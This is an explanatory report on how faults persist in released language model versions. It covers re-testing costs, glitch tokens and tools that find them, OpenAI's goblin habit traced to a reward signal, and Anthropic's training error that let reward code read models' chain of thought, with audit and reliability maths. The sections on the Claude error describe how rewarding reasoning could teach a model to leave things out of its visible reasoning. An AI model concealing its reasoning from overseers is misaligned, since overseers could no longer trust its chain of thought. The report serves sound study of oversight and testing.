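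The computing cost of testing a model is the number of items times the answers per item, times the number of versions, times the price per answer. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a test with 1,000 items and ten answers per item costs $90 for one version if each prompt and each answer is 500 tokens long. Testing ten old versions costs $900. A developer who writes 200 such tests a year would pay $180,000 to run them all on ten old versions. Cacioli estimates that three answers per item are enough for fairly reliable results, which would lower the total to $54,000.

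A large AI company can afford that, but other costs can be much higher. If people grade the answers at one minute each, 10,000 answers take 167 hours per version. Tests that a program can check, such as the comparison of English and Portuguese doses, don't need human graders. Long tasks that a model does as an agent use far more computing per attempt, and METR's evaluators repeat each one about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

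Someone also has to separate known limitations, such as a wrong answer to a difficult physics question, from faults that users need to hear about, such as a wrong unit in a prescription. Old versions will fail many new tests because developers made those tests harder for stronger models. Even a complete testing programme would miss faults whose triggers are too rare to appear in a test set of ordinary size.

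Developers could start with a smaller set of tests. Huo and colleagues suggest running a few quick tests after every change to the serving software and the full benchmark on a schedule, and a similar division would suit old versions. On the day of release, the developer also has the positive flips from the release comparison, which list inputs that the old version gets wrong and require no additional runs. The developer could sort these inputs into patterns and send them to the customers who still use that version.

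## How did unusable vocabulary entries go unnoticed in released models?

Some language models cannot handle certain entries in their own vocabulary, which researchers call glitch tokens. When a user asks such a model to repeat one, it may answer with an unrelated word, make an excuse or insult the user. Glitch tokens went unnoticed for at least three years in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because ordinary text hardly ever contains them. Their cause is now well understood, and testers can find them by going through the whole vocabulary.

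### Where glitch tokens come from

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model. Most use an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, characters) and a sample of text. It finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often, adds the combined token to the vocabulary and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. For example, it might join "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". Common words get their own entries, which usually include the space before the word. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens.

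A string that is frequent in the sample used to build the vocabulary gets an entry even if it is rare everywhere else. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suspected that such strings came from Reddit threads, shopping sites and online game logs. Their later post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces some of them to the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards by posting successive numbers. A reader commenting on the first post suggested that the developers had later filtered out comments without real text, so the model was never trained on the names of the people who wrote them. This is a guess about OpenAI's data, but it would explain why the vocabulary includes names that the model did not learn.

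The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Embeddings start with random values, and training adjusts them as the tokens appear in the text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that if a token never appears, its input embedding stays near its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them, so training also changes the embeddings of unused tokens. Each step makes these tokens less likely as predictions, which pushes their embeddings in a common direction. In either case, the embedding holds almost no information about the text the token stands for.

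Comparisons between models support this explanation. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 such tokens in the largest GPT-2 and 200 in GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that combines GPT-2's tokenizer with different training text. They confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built its tokenizer from the model's own training dataset, but 178 in OLMo, another open model that uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training text.

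### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins found the faulty entries by accident while participating in SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. Their method depends on related tokens having similar embeddings. To study this, they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The same few strings kept appearing, although they were unrelated to the other tokens in the cluster.

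Many of these strings had embeddings close to the centre of the entire vocabulary. In GPT-J, the embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from the centre, while the average distance was 1.003.

Rumbelow and Watkins could not explain the strings by searching the web, so they asked ChatGPT about them. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then tried `davinci-instruct-beta`, a GPT-3 model that let them switch off random sampling. It repeated " guiIcon" as "idiosyncrasy" and answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Some answers changed between attempts, although switching off random sampling should have made them identical.

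Next, they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Automatic matching eliminated all but a few thousand, and a further check with ChatGPT reduced the list to 374. They classified 133 of these as "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed as "website".

GPT-2 had the fault as well. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins asked three models to repeat 85 of the odd tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words. Each prompt began with three examples of correct repetition.

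| Model | Odd tokens repeated | English words repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

### How long detection took

Rumbelow and Watkins published their first post on 5 February 2023. Three days earlier, a user in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) had invited others to make GPT-3 repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The thread also describes using such tokens to identify the base model behind an instruction-following model, so at least one person already knew about the behaviour.

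If the thread counts as the first report, detecting glitch tokens as a group took between 37 and 49 months, depending on when in 2019 the count starts. Land and Bartolo confirmed some entries, such as "InstoreAndOnline", in the two GPT-2 versions they tested, but did not confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" in either. They confirmed it in GPT-J, which gives 13 to 25 months for that token. The true figure may be longer, because GPT-3 is older than GPT-J and its first version may have failed on the token too.

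Someone had nearly found the fault more than a year earlier. A comment under the original post quotes that person's exploration of GPT-2's embeddings, which described a crowded spot full of odd tokens as "a sort of wastebasket". The writer also guessed that these tokens were common in the text used to build the tokenizer and rare in the model's training text. But the quoted passage describes where the embeddings lie, and does not report that the model fails when a user types one of the tokens.

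Other models had meanwhile adopted the vocabulary. All GPT-3 models used it, including `text-davinci-003`, and so did GPT-J, with only unused filler entries added. Microsoft released Phi-2 with the same tokenizer later in 2023, after a report of the fault had been published, and Land and Bartolo confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was unusable there too.

OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 a new vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, but the problem persisted. In June 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported that GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in r/counting.

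OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, but Rumbelow and Watkins could still get very strange answers from the older `davinci-instruct` model.

### Why ordinary tests missed the fault

Developers mostly test language models on normal text, which hardly ever contains these strings. The forum post *Glitch Token Catalog* counts how many of 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, contain each token. The glitch token "@#&" appears in only 25 of them, and most of the other known glitch tokens are also rare. A token that is missing from the training text will usually be missing from a test set of similar text, so these tests are weakest for the tokens the model was trained on least.

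Comparing successive versions would not have helped much. According to the Twitter thread, `text-davinci-002` reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "disperse", and its successor `text-davinci-003` as "distribute". Both answers are wrong, so the item would not count as a flip.

Testers could not rely on finding the unusable tokens in the model's output. Training teaches the model that they are never the right prediction, so it almost never produces them.

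A user who hits a trigger may not recognise it. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked `text-davinci-003` about the game studio Nitrome and got a sensible answer. When they deleted one space, so that the question contained "TheNitrome", the tokenizer turned the name into a single token and the model wrote about curry dishes. Most people would blame such an answer on the model's general tendency to make things up. They would probably fix the typo and ask again, and the fault would disappear.

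Glitch tokens are more likely to appear in some applications than others because the strings occur in code, database fields and product names. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in three practical tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. A test set made from a shop's database could have exposed a fault that general knowledge questions missed.

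### Searching a vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins found the first glitch tokens by accident. Researchers have since developed methods to search for them directly. Most of these methods use the model's internals to identify suspicious tokens, then confirm them by prompting the model.

Land and Bartolo begin by removing entries that they cannot test in this way, such as incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. They then rank the remaining tokens with an indicator computed from the embeddings. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they use the size of the input embedding, since unused ones tend to be small. For models that share the embeddings, they take the average embedding *u* of tokens known to be unused and calculate how far each token's embedding *e* points away from it:

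distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) ÷ (length of *e* × length of *u*)

A distance near zero means a token resembles the unused ones. Measuring this distance is more reliable than searching near the centre of the vocabulary, because in the largest GPT-2 model the odd tokens tend to be farthest from the centre.

Land and Bartolo then prompt the model with the most suspicious 2% of tokens. The prompts are repetitive, which makes a normal token very likely to come next. If the model gives the suspicious token a probability below 1% in every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

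They checked the method on OLMo, whose training text is public. The indicators closely followed how often each token occurred in that text. Prompting the model with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as unusable, and 175 of these (92%) were among the 2% of tokens that the indicators ranked as most suspect.

Li and colleagues studied seven models with three vocabularies, 182,517 entries in total. They asked the models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, ran each test five times, and found 7,895 glitch tokens. They noticed that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, and built a tool called GlitchHunter that links tokens with similar embeddings, divides them into clusters and narrows down the suspicious clusters over several rounds.

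On eight open-weight models, GlitchHunter reached a precision of up to 99.44%, so nearly every token it flagged was a glitch token. Its average recall, the share of all glitch tokens it found, was 63.20%. It needed 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than testing every token. It is a good way to show that a model has glitch tokens, but a developer who used it to block all of them would miss more than a third on average.

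Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) developed GlitchProber, which detects glitch tokens using the values in a model's intermediate layers. It first tests a small sample of tokens by prompting. It then trains a simple classifier on the intermediate-layer values for those tokens and applies it to the rest of the vocabulary. On five open-weight models, its average F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.86 out of 1. It took about 40% less time than earlier methods.

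The more recent GlitchMiner also identifies glitch tokens by repetition, according to Tang and colleagues. It chooses which tokens to test by gradient-based search. The search uses the model's gradients to calculate which change of input would most increase a chosen measure, then moves to the tokens that come closest to this change.

All three tools need access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Outsiders can still ask a hosted model about every token, as Rumbelow and Watkins did, if they know its vocabulary. With 30-token prompts, 20-token answers and the prices assumed in the previous section, one prompt for each of GPT-2's 50,257 entries would cost about $20. Three prompts for each of the 262,144 entries in a large modern vocabulary would cost about $300. The three tools are faster, which mainly helps people who screen many models or work with limited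 hardware.

### How many glitch tokens a model has

Estimates differ enormously, even for closely related models, because researchers use different definitions.

| Study | Model | Criterion | Glitch tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 2 7B | Probability below 1% in every prompt | 20 | 0.06% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, chat version | Fails to repeat | 6,425 | 20.1% |
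| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% in every prompt | 556 | 0.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fails to repeat, spell or count | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Land and Bartolo count only tokens that the model can hardly produce. Asking a model to repeat a token also catches ones like "bsite", which may have appeared in its training data thousands of times inside a longer word but never alone. These tokens cause errors when an application needs an exact copy, but most of these errors probably don't come from a lack of training.

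The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 glitch tokens in a single Llama 2 model, while Li and colleagues found 7,895 in seven models, including that one. Li and colleagues' prompts included worked examples and the opening words of the answer, which probably made repetition easier.

### Glitch tokens in models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have glitch tokens, but people now find them much faster. In January 2025, Willison (2025) linked to an exploration of glitch tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two open-weight models then only weeks old. The simplest check was to tell the model to repeat a string and nothing else. One string, " Nameeee", came back as an emoji or a mathematical expression. By 2025 a hobbyist could try this known test on a new model right away, whereas nobody had known what to look for in GPT-2.

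Tang and colleagues published the most extensive recent figures in October 2026, together with a method for repairing glitch tokens. They tested every vocabulary entry of ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models. Depending on the model, 11.9% to 19.5% of entries failed at least one of the tests for repetition, spelling and length, and 6.8% to 9.6% failed the repetition test.

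A new release may remove few unusable vocabulary entries. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B have vocabularies of the same size, and the number of entries that failed at least one test fell by only about 5%, from 31,040 to 29,451.

There is less evidence for the leading commercial models. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite only two forum posts and a user's bug report, rather than any test of the full vocabulary. The bug report describes GPT-6 endlessly repeating tokens, which could have other causes. Judging by its title, the post cited for GPT-5 is about gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

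### Why testers can check every entry

Glitch tokens are unusual among latent faults because the trigger is a single entry in the model's finite vocabulary. Testers also don't need an answer key or human graders, because a model asked to repeat a string should return that string.

Each set of weights needs its own search, because models with the same vocabulary can have different glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 in Gemma 2B but 800 in Gemma 7B, whose vocabulary is the same size. A token that passes the repetition test may still fail at other tasks. In Qwen3.8-27B, 12,567 entries passed the repetition test but failed the spelling or length test.

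Most faults depend on a combination of tokens, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 127 trillion sequences of three. The hypothetical dosing model handles "mcg" correctly in English and fails only when the surrounding text is Portuguese. Testing each vocabulary entry on its own would miss this fault.

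## How do faults in old versions come to light while successors are being built?

Nobody can test every combination of tokens, so some faults are found only by accident, often while an AI company's staff are building the next model version. They use the new version every day, compare it with earlier ones and look into how its training went, and any of this can expose a fault that earlier versions share. Two companies described such discoveries in April 2026. OpenAI had noticed an odd habit in its models' answers and traced it to a cause in training. Anthropic had found an error in its training process but could not tell how much it had changed its models.

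### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found out. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. Staff began to check for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not worry OpenAI much at the time.

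A regression test would probably have missed the habit. An answer that mentions a goblin can be correct, so it does not count as a negative flip, and a single mention is harmless. The fault is how often the word appears. Suppose the previous version mentioned goblins in one answer out of 10,000. A 175% increase would make that 2.75 out of 10,000, and a test with 1,000 prompts would most likely produce no mentions from either version. OpenAI noticed the change because it could count words across ChatGPT's real traffic.

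A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, which both users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI looked at where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT then had a personality setting called "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

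The prompt explains part of the difference, since a model told to be playful will choose more playful images. But goblins had become more common over several releases, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

### The reward signal behind the goblins

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs for a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI had designed one of its reward signals to encourage the Nerdy style. It used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

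Comparing outputs for the same task is sensible, because some tasks might invite both goblins and high scores. But the comparison does not show that the signal rewarded the words themselves. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the signal may have rewarded that. OpenAI did not publish the size of the score difference or the number of datasets. It also did not explain why the model wrote about goblins in particular. The reward alone cannot explain this, because it can only amplify something the model already writes occasionally.

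The signal applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked creature mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the pattern had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that changes one style can change others too.

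### How GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

Developers also reuse their models' outputs as examples for fine-tuning. According to OpenAI, this can create a feedback loop. Playful answers receive high scores, and some of them mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers become fine-tuning examples, which strengthens the habit further.

A small preference can start such a loop. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 10 of which contain a goblin, and the developer keeps the better-scoring half as examples. If that half includes 7 of the 10 goblin answers, the share of goblins rises from 1% to 1.4%. If the next model imitates the examples exactly and the developer repeats the selection, the share passes 5% after five rounds, though the developer would see nothing alarming in any single round.

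When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

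That increase shows that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but not how much of the habit came from the reused outputs, because the reward signal may also have been active for part of GPT-5.5's training. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, which would be a better test of its explanation.

OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's references to goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The habit may have extended beyond metaphors. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Jakub Pachocki, a lead researcher at OpenAI, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

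Reused outputs can pass on more serious faults in the same way. If the developer of the hypothetical dosing model fine-tuned its successor on the old version's answers, some of the examples would contain the thousandfold overdose. These would be harder to find than the word "goblin", which OpenAI could search for, because a wrong dose looks like any other number. A filter on "mcg" would also delete the correct English examples. The release comparison would not reveal the fault either, because both versions would make the same error.

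OpenAI noticed the goblin habit within weeks of releasing GPT-5.1, though it concedes that the habit may have started earlier. It took longer to find the cause, but had probably linked the habit to the Nerdy personality by mid-March 2026, when it withdrew that personality four months after the release. It published its account on 29 April. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after the withdrawal because a strong trigger was gone. GPT-5.1's weights have not changed, and OpenAI plans to serve the model through its API until April 2027.

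### An error in the training of Claude models

Claude models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic tries to base the reward only on the model's actions and answers. If the reasoning also affected the reward, the model could learn to write reasoning that earns a higher reward, and the chain of thought would become a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still refrained from training on the chain of thought.

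On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected customers could use. In some training environments, the code that scores results could read the model's reasoning. The error affected about 8% of episodes (individual attempts at a task), all of which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks.

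The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already public. Anthropic does not give the share of affected episodes for either model or say when it discovered the error. It says only that it identified several errors in its processes while developing Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the report about two months after releasing Opus 4.6, so it found the error no later than about two months after that model's release.

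Anthropic had already found a much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), published in February, reports that the reward signal had taken the reasoning into account in less than 0.01% of training episodes. Most of these came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. When the card was published, another error in the same model, probably far larger, was still undetected or at least undisclosed.

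### What Anthropic does not know about the effect

Anthropic thinks the error plausibly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but does not know whether the effect is significant. The effect depends largely on what the reward code did with the reasoning text. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would ignore the reasoning even if it received it. But in some cases the scoring involved a preference model, a model trained to judge which outputs are better, and it could have given a lower score because of something in the reasoning.

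The most direct way to measure the error's effect would be to train the same model again without the error and compare the two, but this would be very expensive for a large model. Comparing Opus 4.6 with a later version is cheaper, but the two differ in many other ways, so the comparison could not isolate the error's effect.

Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still older ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts for Mythos Preview had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. The corresponding transcripts for Opus 4.6 came largely from Opus 4.5. Even a model trained without the technical error might therefore have inherited habits from models whose reasoning had affected their rewards.

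OpenAI could track mentions of goblins from one version to the next by counting a word. A general tendency to omit certain things from the reasoning is harder to track because no single word identifies it, and the models it came from may no longer be available for comparison.

### Faults in behaviour and errors in training

OpenAI traced its models' behaviour back to a cause in training. Anthropic found an error in training but has not established how it affected the models' behaviour, so the error is a reason to suspect a fault in Opus 4.6 but not yet a known fault. The error may have left no defect if the reward code ignored the reasoning in nearly all of the affected episodes.

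Users can find faults in a model's behaviour, as they did with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. An error in training is normally visible only to the developer, and users learn about it if the developer publishes it. In its post on the Claude case, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, thanks Anthropic for being so open.

The affected versions are also easier to identify when the fault is an error in training. A developer that has kept its records can look up every model it trained with the faulty code, and Anthropic was able to name Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the same report as Mythos Preview. To find a fault in behaviour, someone has to test each version separately, which is possible as long as the old version still runs, even if the training records are gone.

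In a good case, testers can work out what to try from an error in training. Suppose an engineer preparing data for the dosing model's successor notices that a table from a Portuguese pharmacy has micrograms and milligrams swapped. If the old version learned from the same table, the engineer can send it a few Portuguese prescriptions that afternoon and see the fault. But Anthropic's error affected thousands of tasks that were loosely related at most, so testers can't work out from it which particular prompts to try.

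### Versions already in training

When a developer finds an error in its training process, the next version may already be nearly finished. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after the report on Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7 had the same problem as Mythos Preview in 7.8% of its training episodes, according to a reader's comment on the forum copy of Redwood Research's post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

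Anthropic's *System Card* (28 May 2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that technical errors again exposed the reasoning to the scoring process, but in a much smaller share of episodes, roughly 0.1%.

GPT-5.5 was likewise in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins. Correcting the training process does not fix the old versions, because their weights are frozen, and the correction may come too late for the next release. Customers who move to that release to escape the fault may find it there too.

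### Would a small audit have caught the error?

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error should not have lasted through several models. It estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have revealed it. This is easy to check. If a share *p* of all episodes is affected and an auditor inspects *n* episodes at random, then:

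chance of seeing at least one affected episode = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or about 99.98%. The table gives this chance for each published share, along with the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

| Model | Episodes affected | Chance with 100 random episodes | Sample for a 95% chance |
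|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 99.97% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% | About 10% | About 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | Over 29,900 |

The calculation supports Redwood Research's view of the large error. It also shows that the same audit would almost certainly have missed the small error, which Redwood Research acknowledges would have been harder to spot. Yet Anthropic reported the small error first. Anthropic may have found it by a method other than random sampling, but the system card does not explain how.

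The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every affected episode they see. If the auditor overlooks half of them, the chance of catching the 8% error is still about 98%. If the auditor recognises only one in ten, the chance falls to 55%. An auditor who does not know that the reasoning is supposed to be absent may not report it at all, and Redwood Research's estimate applies only if somebody has explained this clearly. Anthropic reviewed its environments before training, but for other problems, such as ways to get a high score without doing the task. It made numerous corrections as a result, but admits that it did not catch every faulty environment in time.

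The sample also has to cover all the environments. An auditor who looked only at programming tasks would not have found the 8% error, however many episodes they read, because it was confined to other areas. Inspecting a few episodes from every environment would be more efficient than drawing them at random from the whole training run. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments and one of them, which supplies 0.01% of the episodes, always exposes the reasoning. Reading one episode from each environment is certain to include an affected one, whereas random sampling needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance.

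Redwood Research estimates that it would have taken a few person-hours to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that would catch most faulty environments before training. It acknowledges that these estimates involve a lot of speculation about how Anthropic works. It also acknowledges that an audit before the first affected model would have been harder, because a representative sample of episodes might not have existed yet. But an audit after Opus 4.6 might have kept the error out of Mythos Preview.

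An audit also needs a rule to check against. Redwood Research points out that the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear at the time. It is therefore debatable whether that exposure was an error.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the criticism, and nobody speaks for the company in the forum discussion. It had already conceded part of the point in its original report, writing that the errors in its processes did not pose significant safety risks with a model of this capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

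### Testing whether the reasoning affected the score

One reader in the discussion of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that the error probably did no harm, because in office work or computer use the score depends on whether the model completed the task, so its reasoning would make no difference. Others replied that developers often also give a scoring model general rules of good conduct, so it might mark down a successful attempt because the reasoning mentions a plan to cut corners. Anthropic's remark about preference models makes this reply more credible, but it is unclear how many episodes those models scored.

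Redwood Research suggests a test that could help show whether the reasoning affects an episode's score. A program replaces the reasoning in a completed episode with different text, leaves everything else unchanged and scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the reasoning affected it. Another reader proposed automatic checks before each training run, similar to the integration tests that software developers use to check that the parts of a program work together.

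The test needs the reward code and some stored episodes, but not a newly trained model. If Anthropic has kept both from the training of Opus 4.6, it could still run the test for that version. Unchanged scores would be good evidence that the error had no direct effect on the model. If any scores did change, Anthropic would know which kinds of reasoning had gained or lost reward, and testers could look for those patterns in the version customers still use.

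## How long can a rare fault stay hidden in principle?

Until someone has a reason to look for a fault, finding it depends on chance. A user has to send the trigger, the model has to fail, and someone has to recognise the failure and report it. The average time this takes can be calculated from three quantities, but no company has published them for a commercial model, so the worked examples below use illustrative numbers.

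### The expected wait

Let *p* be the probability that a query fails because of the fault. It is the chance that the query contains the trigger multiplied by the chance that the model then fails. If one query in 200,000 contains the trigger and the model fails on one in five of those, *p* is one in a million.

Let *d* be the probability that someone recognises a failure and reports it. Each query then leads to a report with probability *p* × *d*, so the first report takes 1 ÷ (*p* × *d*) queries on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. If the version receives *n* queries a day:

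expected wait in days = 1 ÷ (*p* × *d* × *n*)

With *p* = 0.000001 and *d* = 0.01, the first report takes 100 million queries on average. The time this takes depends on how many queries the version receives per day.

| Queries a day | Failures a day | Expected wait | Chance of a report within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 10 days | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 days | 97% |
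| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 days (2.7 years) | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 days (27 years) | 4% |

The wait can be much shorter or longer than the average. At 10,000 queries a day, a report has a 5% chance of coming within 17 months and a 5% chance of taking more than 82 years. Hosted versions don't stay in service for decades, so most such faults would still be latent when the provider retires the version.

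On average, a version fails 1 ÷ *d* times, or 100 times, up to and including the first failure that somebody reports. This average does not depend on traffic, but a busy version reaches 100 failures in days and a quiet one in decades.

Traffic also changes over a version's life. Suppose a version receives 10 million queries a day for 180 days and 10,000 a day after its replacement. The drop is steep, but GPT-4o's share of ChatGPT use also became tiny. The version handles 1.8 billion queries before its replacement and would need 493 years to handle as many again at the lower rate. A fault with a *p* of one in 100 million has a 16% chance of being reported before the replacement. If nobody has reported it by then, the expected wait for a report is about 2,700 more years. If people find a rare fault only by chance, they will probably find it while the version is new or not at all.

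### What a test without failures rules out

A developer could try to find the fault before release by running many tests. If every test passes, the fault may still be there, but there is a limit to how often it can occur. By the same reasoning as for the audit of training episodes, the chance that a fault with probability *p* causes no failure in *m* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is close to e^(−*pm*) when *p* is small (e is the constant 2.718). This chance equals 5% when *p* × *m* is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

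after *m* tests without a failure, *p* is below about 3 ÷ *m* with 95% confidence

"95% confidence" means that a fault with a higher *p* would have caused at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. At that level, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A benchmark with 1,000 items can rule out only rates above 0.3%, and it would miss a one-in-a-million fault 99.9% of the time.

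At the prices and grading speed assumed earlier for testing old versions, 3 million tests would cost $27,000 to run and take people 50,000 hours to grade, so a program would have to do the grading.

*Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) says that this kind of testing requires inputs that are statistically representative of real use and an oracle that detects wrong outputs. If the oracle misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *m*. Repeating the same prompts does not make the inputs representative. A developer could reach 3 million tests by running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each, which would show that failures are very rare on those prompts, but up to 0.3% of other prompts could still contain a trigger.

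According to Littlewood, software that has run for *x* hours without a failure has only about a 50:50 chance of running for another *x* hours without one, even when *x* is large. The same holds for queries if the tester starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely. After *m* tests have passed, the chance that another *m* all pass is then (*m* + 1) ÷ (2*m* + 1), or about one half. A version with 10 million queries a day would handle the next 3 million in about seven hours.

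Time also limits which faults testing can find in safety-critical software. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), even the best statistical testing can only find faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation, which is more than 11 years. Developers can test language models faster by running millions of queries in parallel, but recognising the wrong answers is harder than running the queries.

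### A limit on all unseen faults together

These calculations treat one fault at a time, but a model probably has many, and nobody knows their probabilities. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that we can still put an upper limit on how often all the unseen faults together cause failures.

Their argument works with queries as the measure of use. A fault with probability *p* has caused no failure after *t* queries with probability e^(−*pt*). On average, it therefore adds this much to the rate of failures from faults that nobody has seen yet:

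*p* × e^(−*pt*)

If *p* is large, the fault has almost certainly appeared already. If *p* is tiny, the fault is probably still unseen but will rarely cause a failure. The contribution is largest somewhere in between. Its derivative with respect to *p* is e^(−*pt*) × (1 − *pt*), which is zero when *p* = 1 ÷ *t*. Substituting this value gives a maximum of 1 ÷ (e × *t*) for one fault, so for *N* faults:

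expected rate of not-yet-seen failures ≤ *N* ÷ (e × *t*)

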